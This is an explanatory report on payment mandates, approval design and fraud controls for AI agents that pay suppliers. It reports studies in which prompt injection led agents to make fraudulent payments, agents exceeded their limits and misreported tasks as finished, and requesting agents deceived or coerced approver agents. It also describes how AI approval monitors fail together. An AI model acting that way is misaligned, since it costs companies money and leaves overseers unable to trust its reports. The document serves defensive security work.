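Payment companies are developing mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy or pay. A mandate is harder to fake than a click on "allow". Shops and banks can check the signature before money moves, and changing the record after it is signed makes the signature invalid.

### The two mandates in Google's protocol

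Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the problem that existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

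- The **shopping agent** finds the goods and assembles the order.
- The **merchant** sells them.
- The **credential provider** supplies the user's payment details.
- The **merchant's payment processor** handles the payment.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen that shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent.

One company can fill some or all of these roles. But the trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check on a mandate must run in conventional code. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties check signatures instead of relying on the agent's messages.

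Each purchase needs two mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the contents of the one that covers the money:

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Authorises | A particular order | Payment for that order |
| Contains | The order, signed by the merchant, and its hash | The payee, amount, payment method and the same hash |
| Checked by | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network |

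A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. Because both mandates contain the hash of the same order, nobody can use the payment mandate to pay for a different order. Having two separate mandates also protects privacy, since the payment companies do not need to see the shopping list.

### Buying with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of $199 sneakers, the item in AP2's own sample data. If the user is there to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

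1. The agent assembles the order, and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to the contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
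5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with its order, and the processor confirms that the payment belongs to the same order.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The signature in the third step can come from the user's personal key or from a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. Merchants accept the company's signature because the company is on a list of trusted providers. The company may run both the agent and the trusted surface. In that case, its signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user can operate.

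### Buying later under standing limits

Users may also want an agent to act while they are away. One of AP2's examples is buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user can't approve the order because it doesn't exist yet, so they instead sign "open" mandates that set limits. Before they sign, the agent must repeat back what it thinks they want.

An open mandate can restrict the merchants, items, quantities, price, payment method and dates. It can also allow repeated purchases, with a maximum frequency and a total budget. It contains the agent's public key, so another agent could not use a copy. When the agent finds an order that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents the open and closed mandates together. The merchant and the credential provider check that the order falls within the user's limits, and can require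 the user to return to approve the final order if those limits leave something unclear.

In AP2's sample data, an open mandate allows one pair of a particular sneaker from one merchant, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent signs the $199 payment 13 seconds later.

A compromised agent could misuse an open mandate, but only within its limits. The sneaker mandate leaves almost no room for misuse, while a mandate to buy "office supplies up to $1,000" from any shop would leave a lot. Users should therefore set a budget they can afford to lose.

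A budget also works only if someone tracks the spending. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, but a compromised agent may ignore that rule, so the companies checking the mandates need to keep their own running totals. They must also agree on units. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, yet one of its examples sets it at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read the sneaker limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow $20,000.

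AP2 began with card payments, and its developers plan to add bank transfers. Even after they do, a mandate would not verify a payee's identity. If a criminal changed Harlow Paper's bank details before a company approved its list of allowed suppliers, the agent could pay the criminal without breaking any limit.

### What the card networks are building

Mastercard's equivalent is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, announced in March 2026 and also gave to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 setting out how a user's permission is created and communicated, and Verifiable Intent providing the evidence of it. Mastercard says its record links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Verifiable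 Intent adds to Agent Pay, an existing Mastercard programme that registers and authenticates agents. A version for automated business payments lets organisations set spending limits that Mastercard enforces in software.

Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their agent protocols work together, McConvey reported in September (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

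Permissions that last for months are harder to check than permissions for single purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase takes the total over $300, although the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. In AP2, the user could sign a $300 mandate that expires at the end of each month, but someone would still have to add up the purchases.

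EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, has proposed keeping such information in a shared service called "Intent Services", which it intends to complement Verifiable Intent. Before, during and after a payment, merchants and banks could look up what the consumer had authorised. EMVCo published the draft on September 1 and took comments until the end of the month, but the draft creates no new requirements yet, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to mark the payments they start.

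PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### When an approval protects anything

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test for any approval of an agent's action. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be valid only for the exact action that the software then carries out.

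Many familiar approval methods are insecure. If a user approves an action by typing "yes" in the agent's chat window, an attacker who controls that window can type it too. An ordinary one-time code sent to a phone is harder to obtain, but it isn't tied to any particular action. European dynamic linking ties a payment code to the amount and the payee, and Kodathala and colleagues want approvals to cover every detail of an agent's action.

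An AP2 mandate signed with the user present commits to one exact order. A compromised agent might be able to produce the signature, depending on who holds the key and how well they separate it from the agent. With an open mandate, the user has approved only a range of possible purchases.

Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference code, and its mandate checks rejected every attempt to change or exceed what the user had signed. They found weaknesses elsewhere. The sample approval screen identifies a payee by a name the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identification number, so two payees can look the same to the user. They also confirmed that the budget limits total spending only if the company using AP2 stores the amounts already spent. Developers can fix both problems without changing the signatures.

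Kodathala and colleagues examined ten general-purpose tools for building agents, and these did worse. The action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight tools where they could measure this. They tested seven for a limit on how many requests an agent could raise in one run, and none had one. By their reading, none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

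They also built a system that meets their test. The agent sends each proposed action to a gateway, a separate program on another machine that the agent can't alter. The gateway writes the approval screen from the action itself and sends it to the user's phone, which signs a hash of the action. The gateway then carries out the version it stored, even if the agent sends something different afterwards. The screen can include the agent's explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.

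### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some products, such as Claude Code's auto mode, already use a language model as the approver. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 models from nine companies judge 34 requests, of which 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but looked a little unusual. Each model saw every request in three forms, which were the agent's own description, the trusted display alone, and the trusted display with the agent's explanation. The models judged each form four times, making 6,120 decisions in total.

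| What the model saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted display, with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |

Every model improved. The weakest caught 13% of harmful requests from the agent's description and 90% from the trusted display.

The 30% is mostly due to missing information. In several kinds of harmful request, the agent's description left out the only detail that was wrong. The models caught none of these requests, and no approver, human or machine, could have done better from those descriptions.

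The 16% overstates how often the trusted display leads models to refuse harmless requests. The researchers had filled messages and attachments with placeholder text to avoid using real documents, and this text appeared in the trusted display but not in the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the models gave the placeholder text as the reason. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder text may also have helped the models catch some harmful requests, but they would still have caught 92% of harmful requests even if every refusal that mentioned it were counted as a miss.

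Showing the agent's explanation next to the trusted facts did no measurable harm. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. This is reassuring about the models tested, but the same researchers designed the display and wrote the small set of harmful requests.

Kodathala and colleagues used language models as approvers, along with simple programs that missed details at rates the researchers had assumed. They tested no people, so the 98% does not measure how many bad payments a manager would catch. Hossain and colleagues did test people, and even with their best display, volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests.

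In the simulations, the benefit of the trusted display depended on what the approver read. When the agent lied about its action, an approver that compared the screen with the user's task let through 54% of attacks with the agent's description and 3% with the trusted display. Another approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, so the trusted display made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. That approver then let through 5% of attacks. A company that can't be sure how its managers read approval screens should probably hide the agent's explanation by default.

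### A second device and too many requests

Approving actions on a phone gave no measurable advantage over approving them through a trusted display on the agent's own machine. The two methods produced the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons using scripted attacks, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option.

This was almost inevitable because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, none of the experiments let the attacker tamper with the display on the agent's machine. A second device is valuable when the machine showing the approval may be compromised, as the customers' computers were in the Queensland experiment and one engineer's was at Binance. A phone can also sign the approval with a key that never leaves the phone, which produces evidence for a later dispute.

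The "allow similar" option is a small version of an open mandate. With a simulated approver that usually read the screen, it reduced the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero, because the software rejected later requests that did not match the permission. With a simulated careless approver, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one approval also covered later actions. A standing mandate likewise makes one decision more important, so the person signing it should have time to read it.

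An agent that could ask as often as it liked still always got an approval eventually. Limiting the number of requests and locking the agent out after repeated refusals cut its success rate to between 45% and 60%. Those figures depend on assumed error rates, but each further request gives an imperfect approver another chance to make a mistake.

Asking for approval less often can help if the system still asks about the right things. Under one assumed level of fatigue, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when the approver had to answer every request, and 31% when the system asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% came from actions that went ahead without a prompt. The ranking changed under a different assumed level of fatigue, so it isn't a good basis for choosing a policy.

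### What a signature proves

In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts can show that a particular key signed a particular order and that each party accepted it. AP2 also treats them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but a signature alone can't prove that. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the signing key is a passkey on a phone. It signs a code that the phone does not display, so the user relies on the page to show the right transaction.

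Kodathala and colleagues used a tool that checks security proofs to establish exactly what their own signatures guarantee. An outsider can verify which action the user's key signed. To conclude that the user knowingly approved that action, the outsider must also accept three assumptions:

- The user decided from the trusted part of the screen, not from the agent's explanation.
- Nobody else could register a key in the user's name.
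- The page showed the same action that it sent to be signed.

Approval failed in a different way in each of three payment fraud cases. Pathé's executives relied on the fraudster's own emails to judge the payments, the SpyEye malware got criminals' phones registered to receive bank codes, and Bybit's signers saw a false page.

Even if all three assumptions hold, a deceived person can sign a valid mandate. The Arup employee meant to send all 15 transfers. AP2 is meant only to supply evidence that payment networks can use to decide who is liable, and it leaves disputes to others. Network rules and the law therefore determine who bears the loss.

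### Who pays for an approved fraud

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted to govern business bank transfers, makes a customer responsible for payments it authorised. Those include most payments made because of business email compromise, so a defrauded company usually can't recover the money from its bank on the ground that a criminal lied to its employee.

Under Article 4A, a company can also be responsible for a payment that nobody there authorised, if it had agreed with its bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in 2010 when criminals used an employee's login to send a transfer. The company had declined its bank's offer of dual approval. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had to bear the loss.

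Having a procedure does not always protect the bank. In 2012 another appeals court sided with Patco, a construction company in Maine, and found its bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. The bank's software had flagged the fraudulent withdrawals as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings.

A company whose agent sends payments through an agreed procedure may be in Choice Escrow's position. Article 4A lets a customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the criminal did not gain access through the customer's staff or systems, but that would be hard to prove if someone had hijacked the company's agent and used the company's credentials.

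Britain is more generous to many deceived payers. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, a victim of authorised push payment fraud can recover up to £85,000 per claim even though they approved the payment, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable.

The rules don't cover larger companies or payments abroad, so a company the size of Arup would get nothing. The difference between the two countries is smaller for large businesses than it first appears.

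A payment made by an agent may not fit the British categories. The repayment rule assumes that a criminal deceived the customer into paying. If a prompt injection leads an agent to make a payment within a standing mandate, the criminal has deceived the agent, and the customer may not know about the payment. The customer could argue that the payment was unauthorised, and a different rule normally requires a refund for unauthorised payments. Under British law, a record that someone used the customer's login or card does not necessarily prove authorisation. The bank could reply that the customer had signed a mandate that allowed the payment.

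### What regulators have said

The closest American guidance on consumer accounts is the official commentary on Regulation E, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on electronic transfers. The commentary predates AI agents, but it covers consumers who give a relative or co-worker access to an account. If that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the same rule applied to AI agents, users would be liable for their agents' overspending. But the commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained access by fraud, which might help a user whose agent was hijacked. Whether either passage applies to software is a matter of interpretation.

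In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail financial services. The review itself does not change who pays for a mistaken or fraudulent purchase.

Signed limits could make some of these disputes easier to resolve. If an agent spends $350 under a $200 mandate, the user can prove that the payment exceeded the limit, and the receipts should show which company accepted it. If the agent spends $199 on something the user did not want but that meets the signed conditions, the same records support the merchant.

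## Each fraud control tested against an AI requester

Mandates and liability rules mostly determine who bears the loss after a bad payment. To prevent one, companies will still depend on controls they designed for human requesters, such as phone calls, second channels and second signatures. Each control relies on something that is normally true of people but may not be true of a model.

Suppose an accounts-payable AI agent asks to pay €48,000 to Harlow Paper, whose bank details on file changed yesterday. The manager reviewing the request sees the supplier's name, the amount, the new account number and the agent's note that the invoice matches the order. Harlow may have changed banks, or the agent may have believed a criminal writing from Harlow's mailbox. For this request, each control below works as it is, works once modified, or fails.

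### Calling the requester

If an email in the chief executive's name orders a payment, phoning the real chief executive exposes an impostor, because the chief executive will know nothing about the request. This check relies on the assumption that a request is sound once the real requester has confirmed it.

The manager can prove that the company's own agent made the Harlow request and still not know whether the account is right. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, notes that an agent pays with a credential issued to it, so signals about identity can't separate good payments from bad ones. Asking the agent whether the account is right doesn't help either, because its answer will come from the same email.

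Models pick up false payment details easily. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on working out payment details from documents an attacker could alter. A realistic prompt injection fooled four of the five, and an agent with no further checks then made the fraudulent payment in most of the attacks.

Calling the requester fails as a fraud control when the requester is an AI agent. Questioning the agent can still catch an honest mistake, such as a duplicate invoice. A manager can also ask which document the account number came from, but then has to check that document with someone other than the agent.

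Agents can make a similar error when they do the verifying. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One researcher emailed two of the agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. They then checked by messaging the owner's Discord account and treated the reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof.

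The agents were right because nobody had stolen the account, but a thief in control of it would have sent the same reply. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of check circular verification. One agent described the other's agreement as "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same account. Pathé's managing director made a similar mistake when she asked the fraudster for a phone call.

### Calling the payee

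A callback to Harlow relies on Harlow knowing where it banks and on the phone number on file reaching Harlow. Neither condition depends on who requested the payment, so this control still works when an AI agent is the requester.

Pandey and colleagues prove that the documents alone can't establish whether Harlow changed its account. Suppose all the evidence for the account number comes from one source, and an attacker may have corrupted that source. The evidence could then be the same whether Harlow changed its account or a criminal invented the change. A program that pays in the first case will also pay in the second, even with a better model, because its inputs are identical.

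The program needs a record the attacker can't reach, which Pandey and colleagues call a trusted anchor. Theirs combines a name check at the bank with a list of accounts the company approved when it took on the supplier. Yesterday's new account is not on that list, so their system would block the payment and refer the request to a person, who could phone Harlow.

The callback still fails in the ways it failed in Baltimore, and agents add new ways for it to fail. If the agent can edit supplier contacts, it may already have replaced Harlow's number with the criminal's. If the agent makes the call itself, its report of the call is weak evidence. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer contradicted them.

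Harlow may also have an AI agent answering its phone. If that agent looks for confirmation in Harlow's hijacked mailbox, it will find the criminal's email and confirm the change. This is another reason to insist on speaking to the person responsible for Harlow's bank accounts.

Cost is a weaker objection, because Harlow will not change banks more often even if an agent processes invoices a hundred times faster than a clerk.

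### A second channel

A code sent to a phone protects a payment if a criminal who controls the computer doesn't also control the phone. People usually keep the two apart without trying, because a phone is a separate device. But a company may connect an agent to the inbox, text messages and calendar to make it useful, and anyone who hijacks that agent can then read the code.

Kodathala and colleagues point out that even strong login methods lose their value when the agent has access to them. A passkey stored on the agent's own machine, or an authenticator secret the agent can read, is still something the user possesses in the ordinary sense, but it is not independent of the agent.

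The same weakness appears when an agent has to recognise its owner. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, recounted by Kodathala and colleagues, a stranger changed their Discord display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat with the agent. The agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

A second channel therefore still works as a control if the company adapts it to the agent. Before relying on one, the company should list everything the agent can read, write to or trigger, and choose a channel that isn't on the list. For the Harlow payment, the channel could be an approval app on the manager's phone, provided the agent can't read the phone's notifications or register a new device.

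The main objection to limiting an agent's access is that the agent does less work. This matters little for accounts payable, because the agent needs access to the mailbox that receives invoices but not to the manager's messages.

### Tone, urgency and other warning signs

Companies teach staff to distrust messages that are urgent, secretive or oddly worded. This control fails for an AI agent's requests because the person approving the payment doesn't see the fraudster's message. The fraudster's email about Harlow may be full of pressure, but the manager reads the agent's note, which is worded as calmly as its notes on genuine invoices.

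The agent itself reads the original email, so it could raise the alarm. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did recognise the researcher's message as "urgent, appeals to authority, asks me to distrust established contacts", which is a better analysis than many employees would manage, but it still went on to the circular check.

Models also differ in what they flag as suspicious. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) took correct payments and added a line to their invoice emails that looked like a trace of tampering. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 30% of these payments, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused none. A company that relied on its agent to flag suspicious payments could lose that control, or get many false alarms, by switching models.

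Showing the manager the original email restores some of the signs, unless the email is well written and comes from Harlow's real address.

### Limits, delays and payee checks

A payment limit works the same whether a clerk or a model filled in the form, because it depends only on the payment system counting correctly. The company accepts some risk on payments below the limit and requires someone to review any above it.

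Payment limits need to cover more than single payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* notes that overcharging, duplicate billing and structuring (splitting a large sum into payments below a threshold) are old frauds that automated counterparties can now carry out at machine speed. Under a limit of €5,000 per payment, ten payments of €4,800 would still send €48,000 to the criminal. Running totals matter more for an agent because a clerk who entered all ten payments in a morning might get nervous or attract attention.

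A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to make an independent check. They can still do so when the requester is an agent, and the delay may work slightly better. When a bank delays a payment that a deceived clerk requested, the fraudster can phone the clerk and urge them to get it released. An agent that never receives calls is harder to pressure. However, it may submit the payment again while the first request is pending, so the payment system should recognise the two as the same request. The delay achieves nothing if the only check is to ask the agent again.

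A payee-name check also works against an AI requester, because the answer comes from the bank that has the account, not from the requester. It still has a known gap: it can't catch a criminal's account in a matching name. When Pandey and colleagues removed the list of approved accounts from their system and kept only the name check, it let this fraud through. A name match is therefore not enough to release €48,000 to an account that changed yesterday.

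### Two approvers who miss the same things

Dual approval assumes that a second person can catch what the first one missed. How much it adds depends on two numbers. One is m, the share of bad requests that each approver misses. The other is ρ (rho), the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both approvers always miss the same requests. The chance that both miss a bad request is:

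m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each approver scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the chance that both miss is the average of the product of their scores. This equals the product of their individual averages, m², plus their covariance, which here is ρ times the variance, m(1 − m).

If two approvers each miss 20% of bad requests and their errors are independent, 4% of bad requests get past both. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, 13.6% get past both, because each approver misses 68% of the bad requests the other missed, instead of 20%.

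Two approvers can both miss a dangerous action even if their errors are independent. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, and two independent approvers with that miss rate would both miss about 75%. This may apply to the Harlow payment, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and a second manager who reads the same screen has little chance of doing better.

Dual approval still works with an AI requester if the company changes it so that the two approvers check different evidence. One manager could release the payment on the bank's system while another confirms that someone phoned Harlow. Both must also approve the same payment. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed scheme for controlling agents' transactions, releases a payment file only when both approvals refer to the same hash of its contents.

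Two people reading the same screen remain a safeguard against one dishonest employee, though not against a false account in the company's own records.

### When the approvers are models

A second model is an inexpensive approver that doesn't get tired, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

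Automated reviewers of agents' actions can also make correlated errors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested such reviewers on 1,119 actions an agent might propose, 560 of which they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above. When one judge missed a bad action, the other missed it about half the time.

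Adding more models as judges brings rapidly diminishing returns. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 on language-understanding tests, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%.

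Mixing models from different companies may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models produced less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models were independent. Yang found no clear advantage in mixing vendors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for having several models certify an action, cautiously assumes a high correlation within a family, up to 1, unless there is stronger evidence.

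Other evidence suggests that a second model can catch some of what the first misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The panel in *SynthAVE* also outperformed each of its members. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher asked two agents running on the same Claude model to move a file. One complied. The other refused and later warned the first that the request looked like social engineering. How strongly models' errors correlate depends heavily on the task, so a company would have to measure this on its own payments.

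### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's experiment is closest to the Harlow case because it tested AI approvers on supplier payments under attack. Each approver compared a proposed payment with the invoice email, the supplier record in the accounting system or the supplier's online portal. The experiment paired each of four small models with each of these three sources, making twelve approvers.

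A forged source fooled approvers that read it but almost never fooled those that didn't. Sharing a source, but not sharing a model, predicted which approvers would approve the same frauds. The leading models showed the same pattern. Zanolini writes that three judges that read the same document amount to one monitor.

This suggests a rule of paying only if approvers reading at least two different sources agree. In Zanolini's main test, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both let through about 0.1% of frauds.

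For the Harlow payment, though, the rule could give false assurance. If the agent updated the supplier record from the criminal's email, the invoice and the record now agree, and two sources appear to confirm the account. Zanolini treats sources that draw on the same upstream feed as one. By that standard, the supplier record adds no confirmation beyond the email until someone phones Harlow to check the account.

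Ordinary software is a good second check on a model because it fails differently. Yang paired an AI judge with 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of each action. The rules missed 13.4% of bad actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Zanolini found that one cleverly written note could make most of the twelve models block correct payments, leaving only readers of the invoice to approve them. Adding a program that compared the payment with the supplier record solved this, since a note cannot influence such a program.

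Fixed rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. On cases they weren't designed for, Yang's rules missed 53% of the bad actions. A rule that compares the Harlow payment with the supplier record would also let it through. A rule that blocks payments to any account changed in the last 30 days, unless the phone system has a record of a callback, would stop it.

### Agents that persuade other agents

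An approving model usually receives some explanation from the agent that wants approval. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how much an agent can gain from this explanation. In each of three office settings (a data-protection review, a code review and a review of research methods), one agent asked another to approve something that broke a written policy. The researchers told the requesting agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction.

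| Tactic | Rise in approvals when the agent used the tactic | Rise from giving the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 36 points | 31 points |
| Persuasion | 18 points | 19 points |
| Coercion | 15 points | 6 points |

The figures in the last column include runs where the agent refused or deviated from its instructions. Even agents told to persuade honestly made false claims in 57% of runs.

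These numbers probably overstate what an ordinary agent would achieve, because the researchers had told the tested agent to influence the approver. The tested agent could also keep arguing after a refusal, whereas the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so part of the rise comes from having more chances. The test did not include any payment requests.

In Zanolini's results, no explanation attached to a payment made Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or DeepSeek-V3.2 approve a fraud, and the small models almost never approved one because of an explanation. This is likely because the approvers had a record to compare with the payment. In Smith and colleagues' code reviews, by contrast, agents often won approval with claims about how the software would run. Neither side could check these claims, but the approver repeated them as fact.

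"I confirmed the new account with Harlow by phone" is a claim of that kind. A model approving the Harlow payment should see the phone system's record of the call, or nothing about the call. Hiding the agent's explanation can also prevent mistaken refusals. In Zanolini's tests, planted notes made several models refuse correct payments, but almost never when the explanation was hidden.

A model can replace one of two approvers only if it reads evidence that the requesting agent did not supply. Even then, the company should keep a human approver for payments to new accounts.

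### Deterrence

Deterrence fails as a restraint on an AI requester. Many employees could steal from their company and don't, partly because they might lose their jobs or go to prison. Deterrence depends on the requester expecting to be caught and caring about the consequences. A model has no salary or liberty to lose. The company can stop using it, but there is little reason to think the prospect makes it handle the next invoice more carefully.

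Smith and colleagues offer indirect evidence on how models respond to threats. Some of their requesting agents could harm the approver or a named person. When the approver refused after a threat, it mentioned the threat 80% of the time, and in 77% of these refusals it said the threat had no bearing on the decision. No approval message cited a threat as the reason. That is good behavior in an approver, but it doesn't suggest that threats would keep a requester honest. However, the threats came from another agent, not the company running the model.

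Developers penalise bad behaviour while they train a model, and this affects how it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in 95% of the runs in which Smith and colleagues told it to coerce the approver. But training does not replace deterrence, because it shapes a model's tendencies before the company ever uses it. Deterrence works on someone who is tempted and decides the risk is too high. If training has left a model with a bad tendency, the threat of dismissal will not stop the model from acting on it.

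Deterrence has done little to prevent business email compromise, where the employee is honest and the criminal is far away. But it may be one reason so few organisations in AFP's survey blamed insiders, so a company that replaces clerks with agents shouldn't assume that share will stay low.

A company can still deter the people around the agent. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of humans and institutions, and a company can make a named manager answerable for what its agent may do. It should also record who gives the agent each document and instruction. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could give the agent a false change of bank details and blame the software.

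### Where a model is easier to control than a clerk

A manager can reject the Harlow payment and ask for a callback without offending anyone or risking a pay rise, because the agent is not the manager's boss. An employee in a case like Arup's had to risk insulting a chief financial officer.

This advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that people unconsciously apply social rules of trust to computers, especially ones that converse. Removing embarrassment also does little to help an approver who hasn't noticed a problem. Anthropic's testers had no colleague to offend, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

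The company can also run an agent again with one fact changed, which it can't do with a clerk who has already read the email. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) includes tests of this kind for office agents. In one, a supervisor asks for approval to pay 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The request is forbidden in the version where the notice is already in force and allowed in the version where it takes effect later.

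In a controlled set of 28 tasks, six models completed 89.5% of the permitted tasks and carried out the forbidden action in 3.8% of the others. Changing irrelevant details, such as names and the order of records, made almost no difference on average. The models went ahead more often when the records that would show permission were missing (10.3% of runs) than when the records showed that they had no permission (3.5%). Four privacy tasks accounted for most of those cases, and in the other tasks the gap was small enough to be chance.

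For the Harlow payment, the company could rerun the agent on a copy of its systems that can't send money. If the agent proposes the old account after the company removes yesterday's email, the change of account depends entirely on that email. If the agent still asks to pay after the company deletes the callback record, it isn't treating the callback as a condition of payment.

Several reruns are necessary because a model's output varies by chance. Zhao and Lin ran each test three times. The model might also behave differently if it detects a test, which Smith and colleagues did not control for in their experiments. The most important limitation is that a rerun can't confirm whether Harlow changed banks, because it only shows what the request depends on.

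Software can also enforce an agent's limits completely. In an example from *Provable Compliance*, a procurement agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. Limits like these would block the Harlow payment. A criminal who hijacked the agent could send at most $25,000 a month.

Banks can cap what a clerk's login may spend, just as they can for an agent. But a company can decide every tool an agent has, while a clerk can also pick up a phone or borrow a colleague's password. The payment system has to enforce the agent's limit, because an agent that can edit its own limit can raise it.

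### The verdicts

| Control | What it assumes | Verdict for an AI requester | Main condition or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the requester | A genuine requester makes genuine requests | Fails | Can still reveal a simple mistake |
| Calling the payee | The supplier knows its own account, and the number on file reaches it | Holds | The agent must not edit the number or make the call |
| Second channel | Whoever controls one channel does not control the other | Holds if changed | The agent must have no access to it |
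| Tone and urgency | The fraudster's own words reach the approver | Fails | The original email may restore some signs |
| Payment limits | The payment system counts correctly | Holds | Must include running totals, to catch split payments |
| Delays | Someone makes an independent check in the meantime | Holds | Useless if that check consists of asking the agent |
| Payee-name check | The bank knows who holds the account | Holds | A criminal's account may have a matching name |
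| Dual approval | The second approver catches what the first missed | Holds if changed | The approvers need different evidence |
| Deterrence | The requester fears being caught | Fails | Still works on the people who run the agent |
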